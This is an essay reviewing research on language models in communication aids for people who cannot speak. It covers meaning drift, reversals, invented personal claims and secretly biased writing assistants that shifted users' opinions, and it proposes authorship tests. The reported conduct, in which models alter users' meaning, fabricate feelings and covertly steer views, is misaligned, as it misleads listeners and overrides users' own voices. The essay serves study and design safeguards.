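Part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns in a large body of text. Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from anything else about the person. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The personal details of someone who uses an aid are mostly facts of this kind, and many of them never appeared in the training text.

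Kalai and colleagues also blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting doubt earns nothing, so developers who tune a model to such tests teach it to guess. The researchers propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the deduction for wrong answers to match. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent.

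Their paper is about factual questions, but word error rate creates a similar incentive in transcription. One recognizer output in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* reads "how many rafelles", where the speaker meant "refills". Leaving "rafelles" or changing it to "referrals" counts as one error, and changing it to "refills" counts as none, so guessing can't worsen the score. But a receptionist who reads "rafelles" will ask what it means, while one who reads "referrals" will answer the wrong question.

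Later work suggests that these systems often contain a usable signal of uncertainty, but that it is hard to rely on. *Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that current systems that turn brain signals into text encode some confidence in their outputs, but that it does not reliably separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. A much larger test of language models suggests the same.

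### Twenty models and simulated typing errors

Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues posted that test on the preprint server medRxiv in August 2026. According to Yesil Science's *AI changes the meaning of brain signals* (2026), a summary of the preprint, they ran 20 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on text with simulated typing errors. They measured how often the models' more than 4.2 million outputs changed the original meaning.

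Some of the text came from message banking, in which people with ALS store phrases for later use. The models changed the meaning of 2.2 percent of these messages when there were no typing errors and 60.3 percent when 40 percent of characters were wrong. Each additional 10 percentage points of error multiplied the odds of a change in meaning by 2.30, which would raise a 20 percent risk to about 37 percent.

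Content that the benchmark classed as critical to the message had odds of drift 1.10 times as high as other content, which would raise a 20 percent risk to just under 22 percent. This difference is smaller than the derivation might suggest. Under heavy noise, almost all content is at risk.

The models' stated confidence was informative but far too high. In a randomly chosen pair of one faithful and one unfaithful output, the faithful one would have the higher stated confidence about 83 percent of the time. But confidence and accuracy differed by 32 percentage points on average, and 28.4 percent of outputs with a stated confidence of 90 percent or more were unfaithful. An aid could use these scores to decide which suggestions to question first, but it could not safely speak everything above 90 percent without asking the user.

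Gorenshtein and colleagues also tried rules for when the model should edit conservatively or leave the text unchanged. These reduced drift, but even with the best rule, 18.0 percent of messages drifted. Once 20 to 30 percent of characters were wrong, the models produced more fluent errors than useful repairs. Pooling several models in an ensemble reduced overall drift only from 31.4 to 28.3 percent. On a panel of 2,281 items, the ensemble's agreement with a human consensus was moderate, at 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drift rates must depend largely on automatic judgments of meaning, because nobody could have read all 4.2 million outputs. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the steep rise in drift.

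Whether 40 percent is a realistic amount of noise depends on the access method. Neuroscience News' *Investigational Brain Implant Restores High-Speed Communication* describes a person with paralysis who typed through an implant by attempting finger movements and got 1.6 percent of words wrong. Signals recorded without surgery are much poorer. InfoQ (2026) reports that Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2 got 29 percent of characters wrong when it decoded typing from the magnetic fields around the head, and 65 percent with electrodes on the scalp. The 29 percent rate is near the point where the errors introduced by the simulated repairs began to outweigh their benefits, and the 65 percent rate is beyond the range that Gorenshtein and colleagues tested. The comparison is rough because a decoder's mistakes may not resemble simulated typing errors.

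No users took part in the benchmark, so it measures how often a model proposes a wrong message but can't show how often one would reach a partner. With the catch rates used earlier, a user who spots 95 percent of errors would let through about 1 of the 18 drifted messages, and one who spots half would let through 9. A simulation also can't show how people adapt. A user might learn to spell out names in full, avoid phrases that the model tends to change, or turn correction off. Some drifted messages would be close enough for the purpose, and a nurse who knows the patient might guess the meaning of others. But real users get tired and repeat the same slips, which random errors may not capture.

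Studies with a wider focus are more favorable to language models. *Large Language Models Integrated into Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication and Control*, a review of nine studies, finds that adding a language model consistently sped up communication and reduced fatigue. It also lists hallucinations and unprompted corrections among the safety problems. These findings are compatible because a user can save a good deal of effort on most messages and still have a few of them changed.

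### Changed meaning in clean text

Models also alter text that has nothing wrong with it, because a request to improve a sentence allows them to move it toward what people more often write. Even with no typing errors, 2.2 percent of messages changed in meaning.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the University of Oxford measured this on social media posts. They asked nine models to improve posts on contested topics, make them more engaging or polish them, with a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. They then used software to classify each post as for or against its topic.

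GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test, turned 18.8 percent of the posts against feminism into posts in favor, and 0.9 percent of those in favor into posts against. For Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from 2025, the figures were 60.8 and 0.4 percent. Random errors would probably produce much closer figures within each pair. The direction varied by topic, and on atheism Gemma turned favorable posts into unfavorable ones more often than the reverse.

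Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.41) between the opinions models express when asked directly and the direction in which they push users' text. On atheism, the models expressed favorable opinions but tended to edit posts the other way. A designer therefore can't reliably predict from a model's stated views which users' messages it will change.

The rates are probably a poor forecast for a communication aid. The judging software was right on only about 82 percent of human-written posts about feminism, so some apparent reversals will be the software's misreadings. A request to make a post more engaging is also likely to produce bigger changes than a request to fix its spelling. Many of the posts were sarcastic and therefore easy to misread, although people who use aids are sarcastic too.

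A model can change the writer's meaning even when the request is narrow. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. One student had concluded that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America was not ready, which the reversed reason no longer supported.

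Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models reduced the number of pronouns by 31 to 56 percent and increased the number of adjectives by 40 to 87 percent. When people revised their own essays, such shifts were typically under 5 percent. The models had also received a teacher's comments on each draft, which sometimes called for changes of content and could have contributed to the shifts, but the emotional tone of the essays shifted even more when the models worked without the comments.

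Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about content. Across more than 880,000 texts, they found that polishing kept the core content but made people's styles more alike, reducing the variation in writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent. Both findings can be true, because a text can lose one "not" and keep nearly all of its content, and such a loss would barely change an average over thousands of texts.

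### Kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is substitution, as when "asked" replaces "teased". The harm depends on which words are swapped. Alsayegh and Masood point out that when the speaker said "medicine", "medication" and "celebration" count equally as errors, though only "celebration" destroys the meaning.

In a reversal, the model keeps the message's topic but makes the opposite claim. One post in Tsirtsis and colleagues' test mocked a report of melting ice with "SO ALARMING" and a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral 3 8B, from December 2025, returned a sincere warning with a hashtag calling for climate action. A reader who checks only that the message still expresses alarm about melting ice will miss the change.

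The same output also cited "new research" that the original had not mentioned. Additions happen easily because nothing in the input rules them out. *Assistive Prompt Mediation* describes a test of ten models on more than 40,000 prompts with the kinds of misspellings, shortenings and omissions that disabled users may produce. The models often kept the main intent but made the message longer, more complex or full of assumptions, and the user has to check each assumption.

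Some additions are invented facts about the user. Another post came from someone who had heard so many questions about becoming a vicar that "I'm scared it might actually happen". Gemma 3 27B added the claim that the writer was "half-convinced it's my destiny" and a request for prayers. If a communication aid added this, the user's family would hear about a religious calling the user had never felt. A conversation partner has little reason to doubt such a claim, because people normally know their own feelings best.

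When a model smooths the tone of a message, it leaves the facts more or less intact. A supporter of Hillary Clinton wrote that they needed the campaign "to stop emailing me". Qwen3 32B, a 2025 model, turned this into "a request for an email sabbatical", which keeps the request but makes the irritation a joke. Someone who depends on other people for care may need to sound annoyed, and an aid that makes every complaint charming can make complaints easier to ignore.

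The last kind of error involves details that are true. When Weinberg's model added his religious background to an academic introduction, it had learned the subject from his own messages. Training on a person's messages makes the model more likely to produce whatever that person often talks about. This helps when the aid has to recover a rare name such as Maud. But unless the model also accounts for who is listening, it also makes a diagnosis or a family quarrel more likely to come up in front of anyone.

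## Misled listeners, influenced speakers and doubts about authorship

When an aid speaks a wrong message, the partner normally takes it as the user's own words. The harm depends on what the partner does next and whether anyone can undo it.

### When the partner acts on the message

Suppose a friend asks about a film, and the aid turns "it was fine" into "I loved it". The friend buys two tickets for the sequel. The user can explain or sit through it, and very little is lost. (This case and the next three are hypothetical.)

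A pain report leaves less room for error. A patient wants to tell a nurse "the pain is worse at night", and the aid says "the pain was worse last night". The nurse concludes that the pain is easing and leaves the evening medicine unchanged. If the nurse also writes this in the notes, the next shift will act on it without having heard the patient.

A later correction may not help, because the nurse then has two messages that contradict each other. Suppose the nurse thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a patient like this one is comfortable, and knows that the aid reverses the meaning of one message in ten. The aid says "I feel good", which raises the figure to 97 percent. The patient then produces "I don't feel good". If the nurse treats the two messages as separate reports, each equally likely to be wrong, they cancel out and the nurse is back at 80 percent. Adding "that was a mistake"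 would solve the problem, but the patient would have to produce more words.

A doctor asking for consent to an operation looks for signs that the patient understands it and has weighed the risks. Suppose the patient selects "yes", meaning "yes, I heard you", and the aid expands it to "Yes, I understand the risks and I'd like to go ahead." The evidence of understanding came from the model, but the doctor now has less reason to ask further questions before an operation that can't be undone.

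Errors in legal statements are also hard to correct. If the aid changes "he pushed past me" to "he pushed me", it turns a description of rudeness into an allegation of assault. The police write the statement down, and a lawyer can later compare it with what the witness says in court. A witness who corrects the error then appears to have changed their story and loses credibility.

There appears to be no published case in which an AI suggestion changed a patient's treatment or the outcome of a trial. But such cases could go unreported, because the user may be the only person who could have noticed.

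### What polished wording tells a partner

A suggestion can mislead a partner even if all its facts are right, because people also judge how sure, upset and capable a speaker is. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured this in political writing. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions. One of three 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or GPT-4o, then wrote a second version of each paragraph, which the writer could edit until it reflected their view. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

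On a scale of 0 to 100, readers rated the writers 7.8 points more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and 3.7 points less angry in the AI-assisted versions. They also took the writers to be better educated. The impression changed more when the writer had supplied less. Across 20 such scales, the average shift was 4.8 points when the model rewrote a full paragraph and 10.5 when it had only a number showing how far the writer agreed with a proposition. Someone who enters a keyword or two and lets the aid build the sentence is much closer to the second situation.

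Writers whose own paragraphs ranked near the bottom for confidence gained 18.3 points in confidence, while those near the top gained 2.6. If the same happens in a clinic, a patient hesitating over an operation will sound about as certain as one who has decided.

The changes also affected how readers behaved. Röttger and colleagues gave 802 new readers 20 pence per round and let them entrust some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The entrusted amount was tripled, and the writer could send back a share. Readers entrusted 1.56 pence more to writers whose paragraphs were AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49 pence where the model had greatly changed the impression of the writer, and 0.58 pence where it had changed it little. Communication partners may therefore place more trust in AI-assisted messages that represent the user less faithfully.

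The writers could have prevented this, but edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and most of those edits were small. They had little at stake, and their readers knew nothing else about them. A conversation partner in the same room can see a frown or a shaking hand, which should correct some of these impressions.

### Suggestions that change the speaker's mind

Besides misreporting a user's opinion, an aid may change it. The best-known early experiment on this is *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users’ Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), in which 1,506 people wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side even if the writer argued for the other.

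People who wrote with the assistant were about twice as likely to agree with it in their text, according to Technology Networks' *Using AI Can Shift Your Opinion*. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants for their own opinion of social media, their answers had also moved toward the assistant's view.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up by much the same team, involved 2,582 people in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. One group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which was set to favor the tests. Afterwards, that group's opinions were nearly half a point more favorable to the tests, on a five-point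 scale, than those of people who had written alone. The average would shift by about as much if every second person moved one step.

To test whether the arguments alone explained the shift in opinions, the researchers showed a third group the model's arguments as a list before they wrote. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so writing alongside the model must add something. About 30 percent of the people with the assistant accepted no suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

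The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The team recorded opinions on the death penalty, voting by felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking weeks before the writing task, so they could compare each participant's views before and after it. Participants with the biased assistant moved toward its position, while the control group's views did not change. Dolan notes that the study covers only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the shift fades in a week or builds up with daily use.

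Most participants did not notice any of this. About three quarters of those with the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

### How writing turns into reviewing

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens while people write. They interviewed 19 people about their sessions with an opinionated assistant based on GPT-3, playing back each session on screen so the writers could explain their thinking. They also analyzed the logs of 1,291 sessions.

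A suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had finished working out what to say. Writers stopped to read it and decide whether they agreed. Those who agreed tended to continue from it, so the suggestion shaped the direction of the text. People who had seen suggestions on a topic were more likely to cover it in their essays, even after the researchers accounted for text taken directly from the model. The writers still felt in full control because they could always have changed the text.

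A user who is still deciding what to say has no message to compare the suggestion with, so they may check only whether they could agree with it. They might approve "I'd rather stay home this weekend" because it is a reasonable thing to want, and within an hour come to want it.

Warnings have done little to protect writers. Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, and neither warning reduced the shift. Röttger and colleagues tried pop-up notices, such as one saying that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme, but people edited no more than before.

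Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, a 2026 experiment with 2,144 Americans, found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversation when people had read that its training data favored the opposing party. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found a similar benefit when people made decisions with an AI system's help. The difference may arise because wary readers can discount an argument they know comes from a chatbot, which is harder to do with a suggestion in the middle of their own sentence, where there is no separate speaker to distrust.

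All of these researchers studied the general public, not AAC users. The effect could be stronger for people who compose slowly, since each suggestion stays in view longer and rejecting it takes more effort. It could also be weaker, because people who have struggled with word prediction for years may have learned to ignore it. The experiments also used assistants designed to favor one side. An ordinary aid would not be designed this way, but Tsirtsis and colleagues found that ordinary models can also favor one side when they edit.

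Mor Naaman, who worked on these studies, told Science News that he asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. A user who types 10 words a minute needs three minutes to write a 30-word note first, and by then the conversation has moved on.

### Three months with a model of oneself

The most detailed evidence of such effects in an AAC user comes from Weinberg's three months with the model trained on his own messages. He accepted suggestions in 153 messages, about 2 percent of the total, which suggests that the model contributed little to what he said. He most often accepted a single word, but the average was 7.5 words and the maximum was 55. In 114 of those messages, he accepted everything the model offered. He rated his sense of control over his own voice at 3.94 out of 5.

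His diary, however, records that on ordinary days the model sometimes led him toward points he had not planned to make, even though its instructions included "Do not introduce new ideas". In conversations that mixed research with everyday subjects, most suggestions led toward content he did not want to bring up. He felt that over time the model was drawing him back to familiar patterns and narrowing what he said. Yet he was glad he had accepted the ending about analyzing themes, which he had not originally intended. Both experiences arose because the model completed his thoughts before he did.

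He also began to time his speech around the model, though he had not given up his authorship. On the subway one night, a new acquaintance asked about his research while his phone had no signal. He knew the model was good at polished summaries of his work, so he waited to type until the train reached the next station and the suggestion could load.

Weinberg began changing what he said before the model existed, because he knew that an app was storing his words for training. He swore less, made fewer dark jokes and gossiped less with the doorman. When he wanted to complain to a friend about a neighbor, he went back to his old notes app to avoid leaving a record. Weinberg and colleagues then filtered out another 269 messages as potentially offensive, so the model was trained on messages that were more polite than his usual conversation.

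Weinberg usually shows conversation partners his screen instead of playing a synthetic voice, and they read along as he types to keep the conversation moving. The suggestions appeared in gray after his own words, and several times people took one as something he was saying before he had accepted it, or when he never would accept it. A friend told him, "I am always thinking if you or AI is talking to me." The friend had this doubt about every message, although the AI was contributing to about one in fifty at that point.

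The study has one participant, who also designed the app and wrote the diary. Because he reads fluently and types fast, the figure of 153 is a poor forecast for someone who selects letters with a switch. The app also gave the model only the message in progress. If the model also received the partner's speech, its suggestions would probably be more tempting and harder to tell apart from the user's own ideas.

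### The comparison with facilitated communication

Doubts about who is speaking have a painful history in AAC. In facilitated communication, a facilitator holds or supports the hand of a person who cannot speak while the person appears to point to letters. Families saw children who had never used words produce whole sentences. Griffiths and colleagues report that in blinded tests, the messages overwhelmingly turned out to be the facilitator's. The American Psychological Association and the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication are among the bodies that advise against or prohibit the technique.

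Most facilitators were sincere and did not know that they were choosing the letters. Janyce Boynton, a speech therapist in Maine, was one of them. In the early 1990s, messages she typed with an autistic teenager accused the girl's family of sexual abuse, and the authorities took the girl from her home. A test then showed that the words were Boynton's. She gave up the technique and has since written about the harm it can do. No AI was involved, but people acted on words that they wrongly attributed to someone who could not contradict them.

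Griffiths and colleagues argue that some uses of language models in communication aids resemble this closely enough to raise the same ethical problem. They use casuistry, a method that settles a new case by comparing it with an older one that people have already judged. In their comparison, the model, or whoever writes its instructions, takes the place of the facilitator.

To show how this could happen, they had ChatGPT play an aid that replies to whatever a partner says, with no input from the user. The partner mentioned rain and a pub crawl with a quiz, and ChatGPT gave pleasant replies about both, but nothing in them came from any particular person. In another simulation, they gave ChatGPT a short profile of someone from Mansfield who likes Marvel comics and Manchester City, and it produced friendly opening lines on those subjects. If a carer wrote such a profile for a user and got it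 wrong, the user could end up talking to strangers about a football team they don't care about.

Both examples are simulations, and Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that every aid with a language model would turn into what they call "techno-FC". They think the important difference is whether the user understands the message and has chosen it or helped to make it. SpeakFaster users enter the initials and pick the sentence themselves, with nobody touching their hands. Their aid can also store what they typed separately from what the model added, whereas no facilitator could have separated the user's words from their own. The comparison with facilitated communication fits much better when the user cannot read the output or the aid speaks before the user has done anything.

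They also defend a kind of help that might look similar. In one published conversation, a therapist and a child discuss a photograph. The therapist asks how the child felt and who the story is about, and the child uses an aid to select "nervous", "me" and "Mom". The therapist writes the answers down and asks for more. The two are building the story together and can both see who contributed what, whereas a partner who hears a model's finished sentence can't.

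### Running a message-passing test on an AI aid

Message-passing tests exposed facilitated communication. In these tests, the examiner gives the user information that the facilitator doesn't have, then asks the user to communicate it. For example, the examiner shows the user a picture of a key while the facilitator is out of the room. In another version, the user and facilitator each look at a picture the other can't see, and sometimes the pictures differ. If the user sees a key, the facilitator sees a cup and the message is "cup", the facilitator wrote it.

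An examiner could run the same test on an AI aid. The user would see a picture in private, with the aid's camera and microphone off, and then answer a partner's questions about it. Someone who had not seen the picture would read the messages and choose the matching picture from a set of four. Interpreting the result requires three conditions.

| Condition | What it shows |
|---|---|
| User answers with suggestions off | Whether the user can convey the information by their usual method |
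| User answers with suggestions on | Whether the information still gets through |
| Model answers with no input from the user | How often the model and the setting give the answer away |

Depending on whether the last condition is met, the same score can be strong evidence that the user is the author or hardly any evidence at all. With four pictures, a judge who guesses blindly will be right a quarter of the time, and would get at least 8 out of 10 right only about once in 2,400 attempts. But if the model has inferred from the conversation that the session is about holidays, its messages might lead the judge to the right picture 60 percent of the time without any help from the user. The judge would then get at least 8 out of 10 right in about one attempt in six.

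The examiner could also give the aid a misleading context, just as a facilitator can be shown a different picture from the user's. For example, the user could see a picture of a dentist while the aid picks up the partner chatting about the beach. A message about sand would then come from the model. Some pictures should show something surprising, such as a dog in a bath full of oranges, because a model can guess ordinary details, such as a dog being on a lead, without the user's input.

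A user may fail because they are nervous, have forgotten the picture or can't find the word, so it is important to compare their result with the condition without suggestions. If they succeed there and fail with suggestions on, the aid is at fault. A pass shows only that a few simple facts got through. An aid that reliably conveys that a dog is in a bath could still give the wrong reason for refusing an operation.

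Griffiths and colleagues do not report testing an AI aid in this way. They argue from the similarity between the cases, which is a reason to test for the risk but does not show how often a model takes over a user's message.

### Doubts that AAC users already face

Some AAC users have good reason to dislike the comparison. People already assume that someone who speaks through a device is not the source of their own words, and a warning about AI can give them another excuse to do so. *Let's Look Before We Leap* (Zisk and Niemeijer, 2025) distinguishes actual inauthenticity, where the model's words do not match the user's intent or style, from presumed inauthenticity, where partners doubt words that are the user's own. Zisk uses AAC, and both Zisk and Niemeijer work for AssistiveWare, which makes AAC apps and so has an interest in the outcome of this debate.

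Actual and presumed inauthenticity call for different remedies. Better models and better checking would reduce actual inauthenticity, but they would not have helped Weinberg, whose friend doubted the 98 percent of messages that Weinberg had typed himself. Testing can also make presumed inauthenticity worse. If a school or hospital required every user to pass a message-passing test before staff would believe them, disabled people would have to earn the trust that others are given by default. It would be fairer to test the aid with a range of willing users, and to test an individual only where there is a specific reason to doubt that the messages are theirs.

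Human help can also raise doubts about authorship. *Reframing Writing Instruction for AAC Users* describes classrooms in which students produce a finished piece of writing by picking from a few options that adults have prepared. Teachers accept this as support, although the students have little control over the content. One could conclude that software should not need stricter proof of authorship than a teaching assistant does, or equally that the teaching assistant deserves more scrutiny.

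Users may also deliberately give up some control over wording. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2025) asked five AAC users to try four interfaces for making jokes in role-played conversations. One interface, Full-auto, wrote a joke based on the recent conversation without any guidance from the user. Of the four people who tried it, two rated it very effective, one effective and one neutral. One participant called it the best so far because it was simple. A joke is usually no longer funny a minute late, so users often had to choose between wording that wasn't their own and saying nothing.

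Users also cared about more than speed. The interface that best matched what they meant let them choose which part of the conversation to joke about. One participant took its line about going from a trench coat to a dinosaur costume and added "... or is it?" to make it more sarcastic, like the rest of their humor. Weinberg and colleagues do not claim that results from such a small group generalize, but they show that a blanket rule against machine-written messages would take away something that at least some users want.

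Zisk and Niemeijer think that independent, expert AAC users should have the right to make such trades. They add that fully literate people with significant motor disabilities are the most likely to benefit, since they replace a lot of typing with some reading. I find it hard to see a good objection to this for jokes and small talk. A child who is still learning to read is in a different position because they can't judge what they are giving up. A literate adult's right to use a suggested joke also doesn't settle whether a surgeon may treat a suggested message as consent.

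### Whether to tell the partner

Telling partners when AI has helped is an obvious way to protect them, but it can harm the writer's reputation. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) collected 990 evaluations from 261 participants, who judged the writers of six kinds of text. Learning about AI help generally made readers see the writer as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable. The drop was steepest for social and personal writing, which is most of what people use a communication aid for.

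This is awkward when compared with the results of Röttger and colleagues. AI help made readers trust writers more when it was hidden and less when it was disclosed. Neither reaction depends on whether the message matches what the writer meant, which is what a partner needs to know.

Readers in Nakano and colleagues' study objected partly because the author seemed to have made less effort. That objection makes little sense when someone has spent a minute choosing a sentence with their eyes, and partners who understand this may be more forgiving. Other partners may be harsher, and AAC users in earlier research by Valencia and colleagues worried that partners would think them lazy or unable to communicate if they used AI-generated replies. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

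A general announcement, such as a label on the device saying it uses AI, is probably the worst option. It encourages partners to doubt everything, as Weinberg's friend did, and doesn't help them decide which sentence to ask about. In everyday conversation, the user should decide whether to mention AI, since people do not announce that a friend helped them with a birthday toast.

The balance changes when a mistake could injure someone or end up in court. In those cases, the partner should know which words came from the user and which from the model, not just that AI was involved. If a doctor can see that the patient entered "yes" and the model added that they understood the risks, the doctor knows to ask about the risks again. For a witness statement, the aid could keep the user's input next to the final text, so that a later correction doesn't look like a change of story.

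Such a record can discourage users from speaking freely. Weinberg stopped gossiping because his app was keeping his words. A log that protects a witness in a police station would also contain anything they had said about their neighbors that morning, so the user should be able to switch it on for the interview and off afterwards.

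## Limiting what the model may add

Labels and logs help only after a model has added words to a message, but designers can also limit what it may add. The main choices are the length of a suggestion, how closely it must match the user's input, what else the model sees, which personal facts it may use, and when it should offer nothing. Most limits slow the user down, so one that is worth the delay in a doctor's office may not be worth it in a bar.

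### Words, phrases or whole sentences

A suggested sentence saves more keystrokes than a suggested word but takes longer to check.

Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*. They had 120 members of the public answer emails as if they worked for a legislator, some with suggestions from GPT-3. People who received complete drafts took 8.5 minutes on average to finish three replies, while those who wrote alone took 16.4 minutes. About three quarters of the text in the draft group's replies came from the model, and the group left about a quarter of the drafts unedited. People who could request single sentences kept a stronger sense of control but took 15.8 minutes, almost four of them spent choosing among suggestions. Single sentences would probably save much more time for someone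 who needs several seconds to select a letter.

An aid can offer a long suggestion and let the user accept only part of it. The app that Weinberg and colleagues built could propose a paragraph, and Weinberg could accept it up to any word he chose. This limits what enters the message, but a partner reading the screen still sees the rest of the suggestion.

### Expanding initials, step by step

Abbreviation expansion, the method behind SpeakFaster, leaves the model much less room to add or drop words, because each word must match an initial in the abbreviation. *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method.

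Suppose the user wants to say "I saw him play in the bedroom" and types "ishpitb". The software passes these letters and the conversation so far to the model, which writes 128 attempts at the full sentence. A filter discards every attempt whose words don't start with those letters in that order. The software then shows the user the five most frequent of the remaining sentences.

The filter makes the limit dependable because it removes any sentence with the wrong initials, even when the model fails to follow an instruction, as Weinberg's model sometimes did.

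The abbreviation rules also affect which errors the model can make. In the 2022 version, "can't" becomes "ct", so "I can't eat nuts" is "icten", and the model can't expand it to "I can eat nuts", which is "icen". Digits stay as they are, so "see you at 10 o'clock" becomes "sya10oc" and the model can't change the hour. SpeakFaster, the later system, shortens "can't" to "c" to make the rules easier to learn. Both sentences about nuts then become "icen", and the user has to read the list to tell them apart.

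A strict filter can also exclude the right sentence when the user makes a typing error. In a simulation with typos in about 13 percent of characters, the share of replies for which the right sentence was among the five suggestions fell from 74 to 45 percent. Training the model on abbreviations with typos raised it to 61 percent. But to tolerate typos, the filter has to accept letters from neighboring keys, so a typed "b" might also stand for "v" or "n". A user with an unsteady hand therefore gets a looser filter, which can let more wrong sentences through.

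### When the intended sentence is not on the list

In the 2022 study, a user whose sentence did not appear had to start again. For example, "I saw him play in the bedroom" has 29 characters, including spaces. Typing its seven initials saves 76 percent of the keystrokes if the sentence is on the list. If it isn't, the user types the initials and then all 29 characters, 24 percent more than typing the sentence normally. On replies in one set of test dialogues, the average saving was 73.5 percent when the sentence appeared and 49 percent when Cai and colleagues included the failures.

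*Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) presents SpeakFaster, which gives users two ways to correct a wrong suggestion. In one, a user who means "bedroom" but is offered "I saw him play in the backyard" selects that sentence and then the word "backyard". A second model lists other words that begin with "b" and fit the sentence, and the user picks "bedroom".

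If more than a word or two is wrong, the user presses "Spell", selects one of the initials and starts typing that word. The model proposes new sentences after every letter, so "bedr" may be enough. If that fails, the user can spell out more words, and in the worst case all of them, so they can write any sentence, however unusual. This is especially important for names, because the 2022 model tended to replace an uncommon name with a more common one.

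Users may not bother to fix a near miss, such as "yes" for "yeah". Cai and colleagues point out that the resulting sentence can convey the right content but still leave people feeling that they don't sound like themselves.

### What SpeakFaster saved, and for whom

SpeakFaster's best-known result is that it saved 57 percent more motor actions than a traditional predictive keyboard. This figure comes from an offline simulation of an ideal user, who makes no mistakes and selects the right option as soon as it appears. The detailed results in the same paper show a smaller advantage. SpeakFaster saved 65.7 percent of keystrokes and Google's phone keyboard saved 48.2 percent, so SpeakFaster's saving was about 36 percent larger. For a text of 100 characters, that means about 34 keystrokes instead of 52.

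The simulation used sentences of at most ten words and gave the model all the earlier turns of the conversation. Initials alone were enough for about two thirds of the sentences with that context, compared with about one third without it.

Cai and colleagues then tested the system with 19 people who did not use AAC and typed by hand on a phone. They were 13 percent faster on average when they followed a script but 10 percent slower when they made up their own replies. Composing a reply while turning it into initials seems to have slowed them more than the saved keystrokes helped.

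The two men with ALS, who typed with their eyes, gained much more. One practiced for about four hours and then wrote 61 percent faster in scripted dialogues than with his usual keyboard. He was also 46 percent faster in free conversation, but the sample was so small that this could be chance. The other entered 27 phrases on six days and was 29 percent faster than in his daily life. That comparison is loose, because he used SpeakFaster in test dialogues with a researcher and his usual keyboard with relatives and caregivers.

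Users saved 32 to 36 percent of keystrokes, about half of what the simulation predicted, because real users mistype and pick the wrong option. Reading the suggestions also took time. The man in the lab needed 3.5 to 5 seconds for each keypress, about 13 seconds to choose a sentence in the scripted dialogues, and 21 seconds in free conversation. Choosing a single replacement word took 5 to 7 seconds. He still saved time because his keypresses were so slow. At four seconds per keypress, typing seven initials and spending 13 seconds choosing a sentence takes 41 seconds, while typing all 29 characters takes almost two minutes.

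These results come from an older Google model. A current one would probably find the right sentence more often, but reading the list would take just as long.

### Keywords leave more to the model

Keyword systems require even less typing. In *KWickChat* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), the user enters a few content words, and GPT-2, a 2019 model, builds four sentences around them. The model also receives up to three earlier exchanges and a "persona", a short list of facts about the user.

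One simulated user had the persona facts "i like to go hunting" and "i like to shoot a bow", and entered "remodel bow hunting". Two of the four suggestions would have had the user say that they did not have a bow. Another simulated user had a persona that listened to rap music. When that user entered "nice what book" to ask a partner about a book, one suggestion was "that's nice. i am listening to rap music right now." This suggestion left out two of the three keywords and turned a general fact about the user into a claim about what they were doing at that moment.

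Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but they can't recover information that the user never entered. The table compares initials with keywords on some errors from earlier examples. It assumes that the aid follows the 2022 rules for initials and always uses every keyword.

| Intended message | Wrong version | Do initials rule it out? | Do keywords rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Dad to come after lunch | Ask Dad to come for lunch | Yes | No, "Dad come lunch" fits both |
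| The pain is worse at night | The pain was worse last night | Yes | No, "pain worse night" fits both |
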